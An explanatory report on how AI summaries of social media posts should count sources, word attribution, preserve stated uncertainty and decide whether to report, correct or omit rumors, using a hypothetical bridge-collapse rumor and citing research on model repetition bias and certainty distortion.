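Metales and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable model, accepted 76 percent of false claims after three identical reports and all of them after three reports in different words. An influence campaign would therefore benefit from rewriting its posts. When a note said that the identical reports were reprints of one story, the model accepted none of the false claims. But it also rejected every true claim about invented people when the note was attached, although it had accepted about 64 percent of claims from a single report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather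 than as information about the number of sources. A summarizer that reacted this way could have discarded Li Wenliang's warning, which also traced back to a few people.

Telling a model that a claim is popular can also change its answer. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, added one sentence to multiple-choice questions that four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had answered correctly. The models switched to a particular wrong option 12.5 percent of the time when the sentence said that most people had chosen it, and 41.1 percent of the time when it said that a subject expert had. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, which may have made the models easier to sway. Still, a post that begins "structural engineer here" may persuade a model more than a large number of reposts, even though anyone can claim to be an engineer.

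### One entry per source

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about how to arrange the input. The experiments kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only how many records contained them. Splitting text from one source into four records raised its influence on four small models by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging text from four sources into one record lowered its influence by 9 to 32 points. Matching the length and layout of the prompts did not change the direction of the effect.

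Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ross and colleagues with a seemingly conflicting result. Duplicates and paraphrases did little to help models answer questions about fictional material correctly, while diverse documents helped a lot. Both findings may be true, because copies can make a wrong answer more persuasive without making right answers more common.

Removing copied reports before a model processes them reduces how often it accepts false claims. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and used software to keep one report from each chain of copies. The share of copied falsehoods that phi4 accepted fell from around 60 percent to 9 percent, and Llama 3.2's fell from a similar level to 7 percent. The filtering also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. When the copies were rewrites with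 invented details, phi4 still accepted 34 percent of the falsehoods after filtering, and Llama 3.2 accepted 25 percent.

Shao and colleagues found almost no improvement on average when they kept every copy and grouped the reports under source headings. Telling models to count each source once backfired when the errors in reports with the same source label were in fact independent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction faithfully, and their probabilities went from nearly exact to typically about 21 percentage points off. A summary should therefore count each independent observation as a separate source, even when several carry the same name. For example, two photographers who work for the same newspaper but stand on opposite banks of a river should get two entries.

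For the bridge, the system would replace a thousand posts with 12 entries:

| Source | Report | Other posts that repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the first post, location unknown | The bridge has collapsed | 879 |
| One photographer | Picture of the bridge standing, time not confirmed | 0 |
| Another photographer | Picture of the bridge standing, time not confirmed | 0 |
| Officials | The bridge is closed for inspection | 4 |
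| Eight people nearby, with an entry each | A loud noise | 0 |

The system can add that 60 people are asking whether the story is true, and leave out the jokes. It should keep the repetitions as a single count instead of 879 more pieces of text, because how widely a rumor has spread may be worth reporting.

The evidence for this design is strong but indirect, because these experiments mostly asked models to choose between answers, judge a claim or state a probability, and many used invented facts. A model writing a summary can report both the collapse claim and the pictures, in which case repetition bias might affect only the headline or the order of the sentences. A designer can test how repetition affects the summary by changing the 879 in the table to 8 and running the model again. The new summary should describe the rumor as less widespread, but its account of the bridge should stay the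 same.

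## Wording attribution, numbers and doubt

Merging the copies leaves 12 entries about the bridge, which a model has to turn into a headline and a few sentences. Poor wording can hide what tracing the posts revealed. A model whose input lists one source and 879 repetitions may still write "Users say the bridge has collapsed", the same sentence it would write if 880 people had watched the bridge fall.

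A full attribution covers who makes a claim, how many independent sources make it, how they know, when they said it, and any evidence against it. For example, a summary might say, "An anonymous user posted at 2:10 p.m. that the bridge had collapsed, without saying whether they had seen it, but two pictures from nearby show it standing." A reader who opens the story at six o'clock needs to know when the claim was posted, because a claim still unsupported after four hours is weaker than one that is ten minutes old.

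Readers are especially easy to mislead about how a source knows something. Suppose eight people near a bridge say they heard a loud noise. "Witnesses describe an incident at the bridge" would be accurate, but next to a sentence about a collapse, it suggests that they saw the collapse. "Eight people nearby say they heard a loud noise" avoids this and is barely longer.

Some languages use grammar to show whether a speaker saw an event or learned of it from others. Turkish speakers who watched a bridge fall would say "Köprü yıkıldı", while those who had only heard about it would say "Köprü yıkılmış". A model that translates both as "The bridge has collapsed" removes the attribution in the second.

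Not every claim needs all five parts. "Nebius announced" is enough for Nebius's quarterly revenue, because a company is in a position to know its own revenue and anyone can look up the announcement. The summary needs more explanation when it is less obvious that the source would know.

A summary should keep the number of sources separate from the number of posts, as in "One post, copied or paraphrased 879 times, says the bridge has collapsed." "Hundreds of users say" gives only the number of posts, and many readers will take it for the number of people who know something. Similarly, "88 percent of posts" means 88 percent of the posts the system retrieved, and a different search would give a different figure. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) tells the news agency's journalists to avoid percentage comparisons from a small base. If three of five posts complain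 about a closure, the summary should give those numbers instead of reporting that 60 percent of users are angry.

### Verbs and nouns that vouch for a claim

"Said" reports a claim and leaves open whether it is true. "Revealed", "noted" and "pointed out" imply that it is true. Linguists call such verbs factive and test for them by negating the sentence. "Officials didn't reveal that the bridge had collapsed" still implies that it collapsed, while "Officials didn't say that the bridge had collapsed" doesn't. A summary that reads "A user revealed that the engineer took bribes" therefore presents the accusation as true, even though it names a source.

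Other verbs convey a judgment of the speaker. *Verbs to avoid for attribution*, an excerpt from an Oxford University Press journalism textbook, warns that "claimed" casts doubt on what a source said and that "admitted" implies a concession or confession. Reuters' handbook, *Standards & Values*, adds "refute", which means to disprove, and "fail", as in "failed to comment". It also warns that "fears", "hopes" and "insists" can suggest that the reporter is taking sides.

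The textbook also advises against attributing statements with "believe", "think" or "want", since reporters know only what their sources tell them. Grok's sentence about Nebius, "X users see the dip as a buying opportunity", makes this mistake. Some people who recommend a share already own it and would like the price to rise. "Several users called the dip a buying opportunity" reports only what they said.

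A summarizer should use "confirmed" only when an independent source in a position to know has verified the claim, because the word implies that the matter is settled. A second user who repeats a rumor hasn't confirmed it, and neither has a reporter who quotes the first post.

Nouns can also assert claims, and these are easier to miss. "Drivers furious over bridge collapse" attributes the fury to drivers but takes the collapse for granted. If the bridge was only closed, the headline is false, but software that checks for a "said" near every claim would still pass it because the false claim is in a noun rather than a statement. "Drivers furious over bridge closure" would be accurate if the closure is what angered them.

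### Whose doubt it is

"It is unclear whether the bridge has collapsed" could mean that people in the crowd disagree, that officials haven't commented yet, or that evidence exists but the system failed to retrieve it or couldn't tell when a picture was taken. Readers would respond differently to each, so the summary should specify which it is, for example "People ask in sixty posts whether the story is true", "None of the posts is from an official", or "The pictures' timing is unconfirmed".

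A summary must also attribute hedges, words such as "may" that make a claim less certain, to the people who used them. If a user wrote "I think the bridge might be down", the summary should keep "might". If the user wrote without a hedge that the bridge had collapsed, "One user says the bridge may have collapsed" wrongly attributes the summarizer's caution to the user. The summarizer could instead write "One user says the bridge has collapsed, and no other source supports this", which reports the user's claim accurately and keeps the summarizer's doubt separate.

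Letting a model express its own doubt with words like "probably" is risky because those words don't have a stable meaning for it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged the confidence for all sentences containing a particular hedge. If three sentences with "probably" had confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the model's "probably" would stand for 0.8.

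These averages predicted a model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set and worse on questions from other sets. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only to 0.12, but its hedges all stood for nearly the same confidence, so readers could learn very little from them. Models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across question sets, but for most this depended heavily on including sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Models were much more consistent about whether to hedge than about which hedge to use.

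Human readers also vary in how they interpret words like "likely". In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent. Readers on average took it to mean a much lower probability, even when they had the definitions. So when a model writes "likely", the word may not match the evidence, and the reader may misinterpret it. Stating the evidence directly, as in "Two pictures show the bridge standing", avoids both problems.

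### Newsroom rules, applied to posts

News agencies have already had to solve most of these problems. AP requires attribution for anything that someone could reasonably dispute, with enough detail to identify the source and explain why that person is credible. Writers can't quote "a source" without any description. According to AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the attribution belongs in the same sentence as the information, just before or after it, so a note at the bottom of the page wouldn't be enough. AP also says writers should repeat the attribution later unless the context makes it perfectly clear.

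Reuters forbids its journalists to cite "sources" when they have only one. The sentence "Users say the bridge has collapsed" breaks this rule if the 879 repetitions don't count as sources. Reuters and the BBC's Editorial Guidelines both ask journalists to be open about what they don't know, and the BBC also tells them to attribute claims they can't corroborate.

The rules on social media are much harder for a crowd summary to follow. The BBC asks its journalists to take reasonable steps to verify material from the public and to identify it as such. Reuters tells its staff not to use anything from the internet unless they can verify where it came from. AP bans quoting posts by people whose real identity is unknown, "no matter how pithy or amusing the tweet". AP (2013) also told staff in its guidelines never to attribute a quotation from a social network to the name on the profile without first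 contacting the user.

The agencies wrote these rules for journalists who use posts as evidence about events. But when the subject is what people are posting, the posts themselves are the best evidence, and an AI model can check that they exist. A model that summarizes a thousand posts in ten minutes can't contact the users and doesn't know who most of them are, so a strict reading of the rules would let it use only posts from the officials and perhaps a few reporters.

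Reuters makes a similar exception for financial rumors. It aims to report facts instead of rumors, but it accepts a duty to tell readers why a market is moving, and in exceptional cases it will report a rumor before verifying or disproving it. A rumor that has drivers turning around on the approach road is comparable, but not a rumor that a named engineer took bribes, which readers don't need to decide what to do next.

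A summarizer can also copy some newsroom practices. PBS, the American public broadcaster, suggests linking to the original source of third-party material, which lets readers see an anonymous post for themselves. A Reuters editor told the Columbia Journalism Review that the agency might run a cellphone picture it couldn't verify, with a note that it came from a social media site and that Reuters couldn't vouch for it. Readers would then know which item was unverified, which they can't learn from a general disclaimer about AI on a summary.

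In its advice on retweets, AP warned that reposting an opinion without comment can look like approval. It said that a statement on the journalist's profile that retweets aren't endorsements doesn't solve the problem, because many readers never look at the profile. It recommended adding a few words of introduction, such as "Jones campaign now denouncing Smith on education". The same reasoning applies to other general disclaimers, such as the note that Grok can make mistakes.

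### Rewriting that changes how certain a claim sounds

A model may change how certain a claim sounds, even if the input states it with the right amount of doubt. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion and measured how often it happens when models are supposed to rewrite a text without changing its meaning. For example, one radiology report said a heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size."

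If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for one rewrite is

*δ* = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original).

The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which *δ* isn't zero. The researchers also counted increases and decreases separately, since a model that makes both equally often has a different problem from one that always exaggerates.

Nobody can measure *c* directly from a sentence, and existing software that scored one sentence at a time often missed increases in certainty. The researchers instead had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts, without telling it which was the original. It had to reason about the signs of certainty in each before choosing one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the two runs picked different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

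As a check on this judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. They often disagreed with each other, scoring about 0.25 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average of the human answers, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. Human annotators aren't very good at this task, and the judge is about as good as they are.

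In an earlier test, a version of the judge detected 99 of 100 rewrites that were deliberately less certain than the original and 91 of 100 that were more certain. It also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs written to express the same certainty, so distortion rates of 11 or 12 percent could be mostly false alarms. Most of the rates that Belem and colleagues found were far higher.

In a test, five models paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for the *New York Times* and simplified the medical ones for patients.

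| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Every model distorted findings more often when rewriting them as news. Claude and Gemini tended to adopt phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", which removed the original hedges. Human journalists do this too, but when the judge compared the same findings with news sentences people had written about them, it found distortion in only 23.9 percent of cases. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more context and different goals. But it suggests that the models exaggerated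 the conventions of news writing instead of just following them, which is worrying for a feature that presents its output as news stories.

Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on science, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on radiology. Larger models from the same families didn't solve the problem. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7 percent of sentences and the full GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1 percent. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15.1 percent, so it must have lowered it in about 31 percent. A summarizer built on GPT-5.4 might turn "The bridge is closed" into "The bridge may be closed", which could send a driver to a closed road.

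Repeated rewriting can make this worse. When Claude Haiku paraphrased radiology sentences and then kept paraphrasing its own output, the share that sounded more certain than the originals rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. Scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round. A crowd summary may go through several rounds of rewriting if the system first standardizes each post, as Apple's does with reviews, and later writes the headline from the finished paragraph. Writing both the paragraph and the headline directly from the list of sources would be safer.

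Belem and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts for the scientific sentences. The most specific was "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." Together with instructions to preserve meaning and not to hallucinate, it reduced average distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. Increases in certainty also became about as common as decreases, so the model no longer exaggerated on average. But about four sentences in ten still had the wrong certainty, and an opposite error in another sentence doesn't help someone who reads one of them.

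None of these texts were social media posts, and most of the tests used single sentences. A less thoroughly checked experiment, in which the models paraphrased and summarized 500 academic abstracts, is closer to writing a crowd summary. The models distorted 15 to 25 percent of the claims that the judge could match, and they raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. A post such as "pretty sure the bridge just went down??" also contains hedges that a model might remove, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

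Some of the best evidence on informal language comes from *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026), which used a model to summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. The summaries contained far fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder". Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. The summaries read more like an expert's explanation, but they weren't simply more assertive, because words expressing certainty also became less common.

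Another model tried to identify the 64 videos that contained harmful misinformation. It missed one when it read full transcripts and 32 when it read summaries. Part of the difference may come from a tendency to flag full transcripts as fake, since it also wrongly flagged six of the ten reliable videos from their transcripts and two from their summaries. But its overall performance was much worse with summaries too. The loss of hedges is only one possible reason, because the summaries also removed emotional language and made technical and institutional terms more prominent. Both models were small, and one researcher labeled all the videos. Still, a reader who sees only the polished version of a rambling post misses some of the same clues.

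A model can also exaggerate by widening the group that a claim is about, even if it keeps every hedge. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for changes such as turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made such changes in 26 to 73 percent of cases, and the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalizations. Grok's sentence about how "X users" see the dip may also generalize too broadly.

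Peters and Chin-Yee also found that asking a model for accuracy made it about twice as likely to overgeneralize. Belem and colleagues did get an improvement from prompts, but they measured a different error, and an instruction to preserve certainty is much more specific than an instruction to be accurate. For crowd summaries, the equivalent instruction would be "Keep the number of people and how they know", though a designer would have to test whether it works.

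### What readers notice and remember

Careful wording helps only if readers notice it. In experiments published in 2017, Rachel Adams and colleagues at Cardiff University asked people how strongly headlines implied that one thing caused another. People distinguished "makes" from "can make", and both from "might make", but they didn't consistently distinguish "might cause" from "is linked to". Readers evidently notice hedges, but a summarizer probably gains little by choosing among seven of them.

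In five experiments published in 2020, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that people noticed when a news item described a number as uncertain, but trusted the number only slightly less. Giving a range of numbers reduced trust less than using vague words did. This is another reason to replace "reportedly" with a count of sources.

An AI system's hedges can also change how people use its answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people answers to medical questions from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. This fits the advice to say whose doubt it is, though "I" would confuse readers in a summary of other people's posts.

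People forget attributions sooner than claims. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first, the trustworthy sources changed far more opinions. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared, because students had come to agree more with the untrustworthy sources and less with the trustworthy ones. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back.

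In a 2004 review of this research, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion grew more over time when people learned a reason to distrust a message after reading it rather than before. AP allows attribution before or after a claim, but these results favor putting it first when the source is weak. "One unverified post says the bridge has collapsed" is better than "The bridge has collapsed, according to one unverified post".

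Writers usually cut attribution from headlines first, and headlines are often all that people read. In 1981, Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about political candidates, such as "Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia". Phrasing the accusation as a question hurt people's impression of the candidate almost as much as stating it, and even denying it did some harm. "Has the bridge collapsed?" is therefore a poor way to avoid asserting that it has. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2014 that a misleading headline can also affect what people remember and infer from an accurate article, so a careful paragraph may not correct the impression the headline leaves.

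In *The challenge of brevity in the digital age*, Daniszewski tells AP journalists that even the shortest alert has to show that a disputed statement is disputed. If a public figure's tweet is false and adds nothing of news value, they may decide not to report it. A summarizer should likewise be able to leave a rumor out of the headline, since it can always cover it in the paragraph, where there is room for the source.

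One objection to such careful wording is that readers will stop noticing it. If every sentence contains "reportedly", the word can't help them tell true claims from false ones. It also leaves out who reported the claim and how they knew.

The objection is right about "reportedly", but it doesn't apply to "one post says" or "officials say", which readers can use to tell which claim to rely on. The objection is also a reason to leave attribution out where nobody needs it. AP tells its journalists to state obvious or well-known information as fact rather than attribute it to anonymous sources. A summary doesn't need a source for saying that the bridge crosses a river. If the unattributed statements are reliable, readers have a reason to pay attention when an attribution appears.

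### Rewriting the bridge summary

A bad summary of the thousand posts might contain almost every mistake described so far. The table shows it with three successive revisions.

| Version | Headline | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Bridge collapse sparks panic | The bridge has collapsed, eyewitnesses revealed. Users are panicking, and the area is reportedly closed. |
| With sources and neutral verbs | Users say bridge has collapsed | Users say the bridge has collapsed. Officials say it is closed for inspection. |
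| With the number of sources and how they know | One post says bridge has collapsed | One widely copied post says the bridge has collapsed, but its author hasn't said how they know. Officials say the bridge is closed for inspection. |
| With the time and the evidence against | Bridge closed for inspection, officials say | As of 3 p.m., officials say the bridge is closed for inspection. The claim that it has collapsed traces to one widely copied post, whose author hasn't said how they know. Two pictures from nearby show it standing, but their timing is unconfirmed. |

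The original has no basis for "eyewitnesses", since the people nearby only heard a noise. It has no basis for "panic" either, since the posts include 45 jokes and 60 questions but no sign of panic. Both "revealed" and the headline present the collapse as an established event. "Reportedly" casts doubt on the closure, the one claim that officials made directly.

Naming the sources removes these errors but leaves "users", which makes one person sound like many. Adding the count fixes that. The headline is now accurate, but it still puts the weakest claim in the most prominent place, and the paragraph doesn't mention the pictures. The last version starts with the best-supported information and includes the evidence against the rumor. Its paragraph is under 250 characters and would fit Apple's 300-character limit for review summaries, so lack of space is no reason to leave these things out.

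The final headline can also be shortened safely. If a phone cuts it to "Bridge closed for inspection", the officials' posts still support it. Cutting the end off "Bridge has collapsed, one post says" would leave a false report. However, the final headline leaves out the rumor, which is what most of the crowd is talking about. "Bridge closed; collapse unconfirmed" would include it, and might be better once many people have heard the rumor and want to know whether it is true.

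Other kinds of evidence call for other wording. These examples keep the verbs neutral and put the basis for each claim next to it.

| Evidence in the posts | Wording |
|---|---|
| One source whose basis is unknown, with many copies | "One widely copied post says the bridge has collapsed. Its author hasn't said how they know." |
| Several independent people who saw the event | "Three people who posted separately from the riverbank say they saw part of the bridge fall." |
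| People who observed only a related event | "Eight people nearby say they heard a loud noise." |
| A picture of uncertain date | "A picture posted at 2:30 p.m. shows the bridge standing, but its timing is unconfirmed." |
| A statement by someone responsible for the matter | "Officials say the bridge is closed for inspection." |
| Independent sources that conflict | "Officials say the bridge is intact, but two people at the scene say that a section has fallen." |
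| Questions about a claim | "Sixty posts ask whether the bridge has collapsed." |
| Opinions | "Three of the ten posts call the closure an overreaction." |
| No relevant posts | "None of these posts mentions injuries." |

New evidence can move a claim from one row to another. If both photographers show that they took their pictures after the noise, the AI system can drop "their timing is unconfirmed" and state that the bridge was still standing at that time. If the person who wrote the first post turns out to have been on the riverbank, the system should include that in the summary, even though the collapse still has only one source.

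## Handling claims that are false, disputed or unresolved

A system has to decide whether a claim belongs in a summary at all, however carefully it words the claim. After tracing the claim to its sources, it can leave the claim out, report it as unverified, report it with a correction, or wait for better evidence. The rumor that the bridge collapsed belongs in a summary, but the rumor that the engineer took bribes does not, even though both have the same amount of evidence.

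### Leaving out, reporting, correcting or waiting

How a summary should handle a claim depends on how strong the evidence is, how far the claim has spread, how much harm it would do if false, and whether it accuses a private person by name.

| What the system knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Hardly anyone outside one group has seen the claim, and nothing supports it | Leave it out |
| Many people have seen it, the evidence is thin, and readers may need to act | Report it as unverified |
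| Many people have seen it, and good evidence contradicts it | Report it with a correction |
| Decisive evidence is minutes away, and readers lose little by waiting | Wait |
| It accuses a named private person, and only the crowd supports it | Leave it out, however far it has spread |

A correction can also be wrong, so it needs strong evidence. In Full Fact's trial, a Gemini model labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and Full Fact got the same answer after publishing its article. If people are saying that a bridge has collapsed and a system has only undated pictures of it standing, the system should call the collapse unconfirmed. It should call the claim false only after someone has inspected the bridge.

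A trending claim may not have spread widely, because one person with 880 accounts can make a rumor trend before any driver has heard it. The 60 posts asking whether the story is true are a better sign that it has reached the public, provided they come from people unconnected to the accounts that started it.

Waiting for a claim to be resolved works when a press conference starts in ten minutes, but not as a general policy. The false rumors in the PHEME conversations took a median of over 14 hours to resolve, and people such as drivers choosing a road can't wait that long.

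A summary should leave out an accusation against a private person, even when the other tests favor reporting it. In April 2013, Reddit users wrongly identified a missing student as one of the Boston Marathon bombers, and strangers sent abuse to his family while they were still searching for him. His name had spread widely, which would be a reason to report a rumor about a bridge, but repeating this accusation brought more abuse to his family.

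### Whether reporting a rumor spreads it

Journalists have argued for years about whether covering a falsehood helps it spread. *The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) is based on interviews with 50 people with close knowledge of the news business about coverage of trolls, hoaxes and white nationalists around the 2016 US election. Most of the reporters were deeply worried that even critical stories had made extremists more visible. Coverage can also bring more harassment to the people a campaign targets, and it rewards the tactic, so others try it.

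The same reporters worried that if they stayed silent, worse information might fill the gap or a less careful reporter might get there first. Phillips passes on a test that one of them suggested for false stories. A reporter should ask whether the story has spread beyond the community where it began, whether readers would learn something from the debunking, whether they could do anything about it, and whether correcting the belief in some people is worth the risk of strengthening it in others. If every answer is no, the story isn't worth reporting yet. The bridge rumor passes easily, since drivers have heard it and can take another road.

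Those who favor silence can also cite the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations on average, after an adjustment for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. For headlines, the increase was 0.17. It was only 0.10 when people had judged whether a statement was true the first time they read it. Most people who skim a trending page presumably don't make that judgment, so a summary that repeats the collapse claim without comment will make it slightly more believable.

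The argument against leaving a rumor out of a summary is that people who have already heard it get no help. They may take the omission as a cover-up, as critics of Facebook's Trending editors did in 2016. The omission also hides the crowd's belief from people who need to know about it, including officials who could correct it.

Much of this dispute is about different kinds of harm. Harassment and copycat campaigns can happen whether or not readers believe the story, so experiments on belief can't show that it is safe to publicize an attack on someone. Phillips is right on this point, and it is a good reason to leave out claims made mainly to hurt a person or group. The bridge rumor does harm because people believe it, so the experiments are directly relevant to it.

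### What corrections do to readers

The idea that a correction can backfire comes largely from an unpublished study of a flyer about flu vaccine myths. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people remembered many of the myths as facts. If that happened generally, a summary that debunked the bridge rumor could lead people who had never heard it to believe it.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments on that question with 1,718 people. The researchers chose obscure claims so that most readers would first encounter them in the correction. Some people saw the claims as social media posts, some saw only fact-checks that repeated each claim with the word "FALSE" and a red cross, and some saw both. Later questions measured, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far people reasoned as if the false claims were true.

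In the first experiment, people who had seen only the corrections scored 5.40 a week later, compared with 5.06 for people who had seen nothing. This small backfire did not appear in the second experiment, which was larger and preregistered.

| What people had read | Score minutes later | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| The false claims | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| Only the corrections | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| The claims, then the corrections | 3.49 | 4.98 |

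People who had read nothing scored 5.01. After a week, the corrections had undone the damage for people who had seen the claims but made no difference for people who hadn't. This supports using a claim's spread as a test, because a correction does the most lasting good among people who have already seen the rumor. The fading matters less for a claim about a bridge, since drivers need the information only for an afternoon.

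Other attempts to produce a backfire have mostly failed, including *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, which repeated an earlier vaccine study. But *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found mixed results when readers had reason to distrust the correction. A backfire appeared in their open-ended answers but not in their ratings. The paper's example is a city spokesperson whose denial looks self-serving, and a denial from the officials responsible for a bridge could easily look the same. A summary that also cites the photographers gives those readers a less self-interested source.

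Avoiding any mention of the falsehood doesn't seem to help. In one vaccine study that Ecker and colleagues review, listing myths alongside facts reduced misconceptions most, and listing facts alone reduced them least. The order seems to matter little. In 2021, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that corrections that began with the myth were not consistently better or worse than those that began with the fact. A summary should still begin with the fact, because many people read only the headline.

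The timing of a correction matters more. Also in 2021, Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed 2,683 people headlines and marked each one true or false before, during or after reading. A week later, marks shown after the headline had reduced mistakes by 25.3 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for marks shown with it and 5.7 percent for marks shown before it. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies. Telling people later that a statement was false lowered the illusory truth effect by 1.12 standard deviations, telling them the source was unreliable lowered it by 0.73, and doubtful wording lowered it by 0.57. Bare labels had no reliable effect. Each of these figures rests on 16 or fewer results, but they support writing "traces to one post whose author hasn't said how they know" instead of "Disputed". They are also a good reason to follow up with people who have already seen a falsehood,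 though not to publish one first and correct it later.

Marking some claims as doubtful also changes how people read the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in a 2020 paper. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8 percent of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1 percent of those and 36.2 percent of the false headlines without one. They apparently assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines. Adding "true" labels to some true headlines removed the effect.

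An AI system's uncertainty can mislead people too. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave people fact-checks from a model that correctly identified 90 percent of false headlines. The fact-checks didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when the model said it was unsure. Labeling a claim "unverified" therefore protects readers less than it seems to, so a summary should also say why the claim is in doubt.

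### How sure is sure enough

If readers assume that unmarked claims have passed a check, every unmarked claim needs to pass one. The more harm a mistake would do, the more probable a claim has to be before a summary states it as fact.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Let *B* be what readers gain if the summary states a true claim as fact instead of attributing it, and *L* the loss if it states a false one as fact. Stating the claim as fact has an expected gain of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

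*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If a false statement does 49 times as much harm as a true one does good, then *L* = 49 and *B* = 1. The odds that the claim is true must then be at least *L* to *B*, or 49 to 1, which is a probability of 98 percent.

*B* is usually small because the attributed version already gives readers most of what they need, such as a reason to take another road. *L* includes detours, emergency calls and frightened relatives, so 49 to 1 is a reasonable guess for the ratio of *L* to *B* in the bridge example. In the earlier calculation, the probability of a collapse was about 4 percent after the first post and its copies, which is far too low to report the collapse without attribution.

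"The bridge is standing" needs a stricter threshold, because a false report could put drivers in danger. With *L* = 999 and *B* = 1, the claim has to be 99.9 percent probable. In the same calculation, one picture of the bridge standing gives 99.8 percent and two give 99.99 percent, which meets the threshold. But both pictures could be old, so the system should attribute the claim to the pictures until it has confirmed their dates.

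Naming a suspect is even harder to justify. On October 15, 2026, a gunman killed three children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon. A post on X gave a name for the gunman, said police had confirmed it and asked people to spread it. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the police chief had said only that the suspect was a 16-year-old Bend resident. The next day, *The Washington Post* named someone else as the suspect.

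Readers gain almost nothing from learning a suspect's name a few hours early, while naming the wrong person can ruin that person's life. If *L* is 9,999 and *B* is 1, the threshold is 99.99 percent, so fewer than one in 10,000 posts like this one would have to be wrong. The Las Vegas, Boston and Bend cases make that impossible to believe. A system could also have checked this post directly. "Police have confirmed" is a claim about a public statement, and neither the press conference nor the police department's account contained the name.

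Attribution reduces *L* a lot for the bridge but very little for the suspect. Readers of "One post names him as the gunman" still learn whom to blame, and in many places the attribution doesn't protect the company legally either. The threshold for a private person therefore has to apply to any mention of the accusation, including an attributed one.

These values of *L* and *B* are guesses, but moderate errors in them don't change the choices here. An overconfident probability is more dangerous. If a system states claims as fact whenever it is 98 percent sure, but is right about only 90 percent of them, the average result per claim is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 49 = −4. Readers would be better off if the system attributed every claim instead.

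### Whether software can supply the probability

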